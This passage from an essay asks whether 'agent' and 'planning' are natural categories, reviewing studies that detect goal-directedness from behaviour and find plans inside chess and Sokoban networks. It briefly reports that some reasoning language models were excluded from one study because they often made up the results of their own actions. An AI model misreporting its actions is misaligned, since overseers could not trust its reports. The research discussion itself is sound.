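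Can either account show that a category isn't natural? Wentworth and Lorell's conditions can clearly rule out a good natural latent for particular parts. For example, anyone can check by calculation that two batches of ten coin flips don't have one. But someone who believes in the latent can choose different parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend doing this for 1,000 rolls of a die, because their error bounds are poor if each roll is a separate part and should be much better if the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500. A failed test of "agent" might therefore mean only that we had chosen the wrong parts.

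The general hypothesis is even harder to refute. *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes a version on which we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on the same abstractions. When a critic pointed to systems that hadn't converged, defenders didn't accept this as evidence against the hypothesis, and the critic asked what would count. A few exceptions prove little, because "a wide variety" doesn't mean all. It would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if capable learners with very different data and senses predicted the same things equally well but nobody could translate between their concepts.

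Boyd's account allows a clearer negative result, because agents could turn out to be like jade. Researchers might find that what they learn about planning in animals applies to other animals but not to chess programs or companies, and that planning in each group needs its own explanation. "Agent" would then name several kinds, which researchers would do better to study separately.

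## Can agents and optimizers be found in behaviour and in trained networks?

Some researchers try to identify agents by testing whether a goal explains a system's behaviour, without looking inside the system. Others look for plans inside trained neural networks. Both groups had to decide what to look for before they began, so it matters whether their results could have shown that choice to be wrong.

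### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of description. The observer can describe the system as a device, by giving a rule that links what it senses to what it does, or as an agent, by naming a goal and working out what something with that goal would do.

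A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a description of its mechanism would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

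Bayes's rule turns the comparison into a probability. Suppose that before we watch a system, we think it is equally likely to be an agent or a device. What we then see it do had a probability of 0.02 if it is an agent and 0.005 if it is a device. So:

P(agent | behaviour) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.01 / 0.0125 = 80%

If we had started out thinking that only one such system in ten is an agent, the same behaviour would give 31%.

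The figure of 0.02 also depends on which goals we think an agent might have, because it is an average over all of them. Suppose we allow for four goals, and the behaviour has a probability of 0.08 given one of them and almost zero given the others. The average is 0.02. If we add sixteen more goals that don't fit the behaviour, the average falls to 0.004, and the probability that the system is an agent falls from 80% to 44% for the same behaviour.

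Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined an agent as something trying to reach one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. They defined a device as something that chose each move based only on its last move and what was in front of it, which still allowed more than 100 trillion possible rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles, the device hypothesis fit its path far better. The method also classified a triangle that moved at random as a device, with a probability of 92%.

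In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. An agent with one fixed goal would rarely do this, so the device hypothesis fitted better. But earlier researchers studying how we interpret one another's actions had noted that people often change their goals. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the same path counted as strong evidence of an agent.

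They accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and call it a subjective probability. One way to make it less arbitrary would be to count anything a computer program could imitate as a device, and to give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs would work out what an agent with a given goal would do, so every agent would also be a device with a somewhat longer description. This would limit how much more probable the agent hypothesis could be than the device hypothesis.

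### Changing what an action does

A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe may look as if it is there to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that a test like the one in *Agents and Devices* could mistake the rock for an agent, because the test uses only a system's actual behaviour. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The rock does not fit this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

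Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting it is:

- if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- if it chooses left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

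A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. The experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts going left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve, so it counts as an agent.

A further test can show whether the mouse cares about which square it ends up on for its own sake or only as a way to get cheese. The mouse would also change its choice if the ice began to carry it to the wrong side most of the time, but either motive could explain that. To tell them apart, the experimenters can make the chance of getting cheese the same on every square. A mouse that only wants cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice.

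This definition classifies some systems differently from the earlier one. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most networks trained by reward, because their policies are fixed after training and they would need retraining to adapt.

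| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | Device | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Borderline | An agent only together with its designers |
| Trained game-playing network | Agent | Usually an agent only together with its training |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Researchers have to choose the variables before they start, and their choice affects what they find. If they recorded where the mouse went but left out the cheese, the method would identify the mouse's position as its goal. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that agents respond in the best possible way to every change, which real mice don't. And if a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, the method counts them as one agent.

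### How goal-directed is a mouse?

Two of the researchers, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to replace this definition. The 2022 method requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the odds that determine where the cheese is. We can describe the same mouse with or without these variables, but the method finds an agent only if we include them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the labels and gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

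The score measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. We compare it with a range of imaginary mice that pursue cheese more or less competently and are otherwise as random as possible. The one that best predicts the real mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We then take the average logarithm of the probability that each prediction gave to what the mouse did:

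- assuming that it wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- assuming that it moves at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because wanting to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

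An optimal policy can also score lower if its goal is easy. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies for goal areas of different sizes. The score for the true goal was 37.8 when the area was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

This score, too, depends on the choice of variables. Anything that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text. The score also covers only the conditions in which we observed the system. If the cheese has always been next to a lamp, a mouse that follows the lamp gets the same score for wanting cheese as a mouse that follows the cheese. We have to move the lamp to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest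 combining their measure with experimental changes like those in the 2022 method.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask, for example, whether a mouse's goal is to eat a particular piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

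This is too strong. Experimenters can often distinguish such goals by offering the mouse different food or feeding it first. Once they have fixed the goal and the variables, anyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same score. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't use the score to choose which goals to consider.

### Do language models use their abilities?

Someone who wants to win a tennis match may lose because she plays badly, so a measure based on results can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, changed the definition again to separate the two. For them, goal-directedness is the tendency to use whatever abilities one has to achieve a given goal:

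goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. Suppose that two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model skilled enough to reach 18 cm builds one of 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A better measurer that could have reached 19 cm but also built a tower of 17 cm would score only 0.5. (The heights are invented.)

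To find out how well a model could have done, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated choosing blocks for the tower with errors of the same size. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random mishaps and distracting text.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and noted that it should probably take several measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model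 to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

These models are now several generations old, and the study excluded models that reason at length before answering because those often made up the results of their own actions. The low scores may also reflect developers training the models to be brief or to finish quickly. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal rather than none. The study measured only how well the models pursued the goal in their instructions.

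A more informative result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers measured how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower. The definition did not guarantee this consistency. If a model's score on one task helps predict its behaviour on another, the score may reflect a real property of the model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and some had parts in common. Everitt and colleagues say they would ideally want hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas.

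*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins by testing what an agent can do, and then changes its surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with goals that were only a means to something else. But harder versions of the task affected it, as did irrelevant things that looked like goals. It isn't always possible to tell from behaviour alone whether a system failed for lack of a goal or for lack of skill, so the researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity, before and after it reasoned.

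### Looking for plans in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether a network had learned to think ahead or only to recognise good moves by their general appearance. They studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines a network that proposes moves with a separate search through possible moves, but they examined the network without the search.

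The study defined look-ahead as the network representing future moves and using them to choose its present one. To find positions where look-ahead was likely to appear, it used puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

They then trained a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. This shows that Leela's internal activity contained this information, but not that Leela used it.

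To test whether Leela's network uses information about later moves, the researchers altered its internal activity, which is separate for each square of the board. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly different position, copied the activity for one square from the second run into the first, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line. The researchers also found parts of the network that carried important information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.

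*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Leela network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so results on selected puzzles don't establish how it usually chooses moves.

The network can also have a plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions the network loses before it reaches its final answer. The paper concludes that look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but that general preferences the network had learned about moves overrode it. An observer who saw only the bad move might have thought that the network hadn't looked ahead.

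### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. This is why Sokoban is a common test of planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by "model-free" training, which means that nobody had given it a model for predicting the effects of its moves or a procedure for searching through them. They first chose concepts that a planner would need, such as where a box will go next, and used probes to look for them. They found plans in the network's internal activity and watched how the network formed them. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed.

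They also found that plans appeared during training around when the network began to benefit from extra computing time before moving. We would expect this of a planner, but not of a system that responds to each position out of habit. The network's method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban network builds such plans. Some of the network's internal grids of numbers, which they call path channels, store its future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position. For example, if the network has marked a square from which it will push a box to the right, the connection for that move can extend the plan to the next square. The network extends plans this way both forwards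 from the boxes and backwards from the target squares where the boxes must end up.

The network can also backtrack, much as a person backs out of a dead end in a maze. If a path runs into an obstacle, the network puts negative values there. The same connections carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

A probe alone can't show whether a network computed a plan or retrieved a memorized one from a similar puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues describe part of the computation that produces the plan, which is better evidence of planning than a high probe score.

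### An optimizer inside a transformer

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that some networks learn to run an optimization procedure of their own. Training is itself optimization, since it repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors. The paper uses "mesa-optimization" to mean a further optimization process inside the trained network. It studies transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

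Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, and each number is some fixed multiple w of the one before. To predict the next number, we could start with the guess w = 1 and measure its squared errors on the numbers so far:

(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² + (8 − 4w)² = 21(2 − w)²

At w = 1 the slope of this expression is −42. Moving w downhill by 0.02 times the slope brings it to 1.84, which raises our prediction for the next number from 8 to 14.72. Another step would bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 16. The hypothesis is that a transformer does something similar while it reads a sequence, without changing its permanent settings. The paper first proves that a simplified kind of transformer could work this way, then looks for the process in trained transformers.

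The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because a network trained specially for such tasks could learn a procedure that a network trained on ordinary text never learns. Researchers could check this by comparing a language model that has only read some examples in its prompt with the same model after further training on those examples. If, for instance, the order of the examples mattered in only one case, the model would probably be using a different procedure in each.

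It is also hard to say what should count as an internal optimizer. A network could make the same prediction without improving a guess, by dividing 2 by 1 to find w in one step. Flint's readers raised the same difficulty about a program that solves an equation to find the lowest point of a curve. Even if a transformer does improve its guesses step by step, it is only fitting a temporary rule to a sequence. That doesn't require it to want anything, so finding such an optimizer would be no evidence that the transformer is an agent.

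### Did the researchers discover a category?

Most of the behavioural tests detect what a chosen definition describes. The method in *Discovering Agents* doesn't count a system that never adapts as an agent, so nobody could use it to learn that some agents never adapt. Kenton and colleagues mention people as the most obvious agents, but use them to check that the definition gives the right answer. Kornblith would start with people and plovers, and try to find out what explains their success.

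A definition can still correct mistakes about particular systems. In a common way of training AI systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how well they will turn out. A reasonable-looking diagram treated only the critic as an agent, which implied that the system wasn't trying to influence its reward. The method in *Discovering Agents* identifies both parts as agents and so removes that implication. This is like the rock collector finding that she has put a stone in the wrong box, but it doesn't change the definition.

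Between 2022 and 2025, researchers revised their definitions mostly because of arguments rather than findings. MacDermott and colleagues gave up the 2022 definition because it treated two descriptions of the same mouse differently, which they could see without an experiment. Everitt and colleagues separated effort from ability because the two are plainly different. Their experiments then gave the distinction some support, since models that did a subtask well on its own often did it badly within a larger task. If that had never happened, the new definition would have been no more useful than the old one.

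Orseau and colleagues' change to account for goal-switching is closer to what Kornblith has in mind. They started with a model of agents that pursue one goal, observed how people behave, and widened the model. But they kept the more basic idea that an agent is whatever we can best describe by a goal, and none of their experiments could have refuted it.

The work on Sokoban comes closer still. The researchers found that a network plans and has learned part of a model of the game, even though it was trained by a "model-free" method, which might suggest that it only reacts. By examining the network, they corrected an expectation about which systems plan, much as chemists corrected their view of acids when they learned that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. They also found that two features of planners, internal plans and a benefit from extra time, appeared together during training. If the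 same features appear together in many other networks, planning will look like one of Boyd's property clusters. So far, the case for planning as a natural category is stronger than the case for agency, though much of the evidence comes from two games with clear rules and exact moves.

The chess network also shows that planning may not be enough to make something an agent. It can look ahead and then choose a different move from the one it planned, so a test of its behaviour and a test of its inner workings could give different answers. If this is common, "agent" won't meet the conditions for a natural latent between behaviour and inner workings. Researchers would do better to study planning and acting on a plan as separate features, and to find out when they occur together.

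### Can detection come before definition?

Researchers can try to skip the definition by training a probe on examples. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2024 study by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained some networks with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback. Sparse feedback means, roughly, that a network receives a signal about its performance only occasionally. Xu and Rivera then trained a probe to predict from a network's internal activity which kind of feedback it had been trained with, and assumed that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness.

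This resembles the rock collector's method, since the classifier has to learn what the samples have in common. But the researchers had already assumed that the networks with sparse feedback were samples of goal-directedness. The classifier may also have detected an effect of the training unrelated to goals. This is the gold ring problem again, because the same samples belong to more than one kind.

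Jenner and colleagues were in a better position because their probe had an exact target. Chess players can agree on the best move two turns ahead without agreeing on what planning is, let alone agency. The researchers could detect a representation of that move, alter the network's activity and measure the effect without having to decide how much of this counts as planning. In this sense, detection can come before a definition of agency, but here it did so only because the researchers had first defined something narrower.
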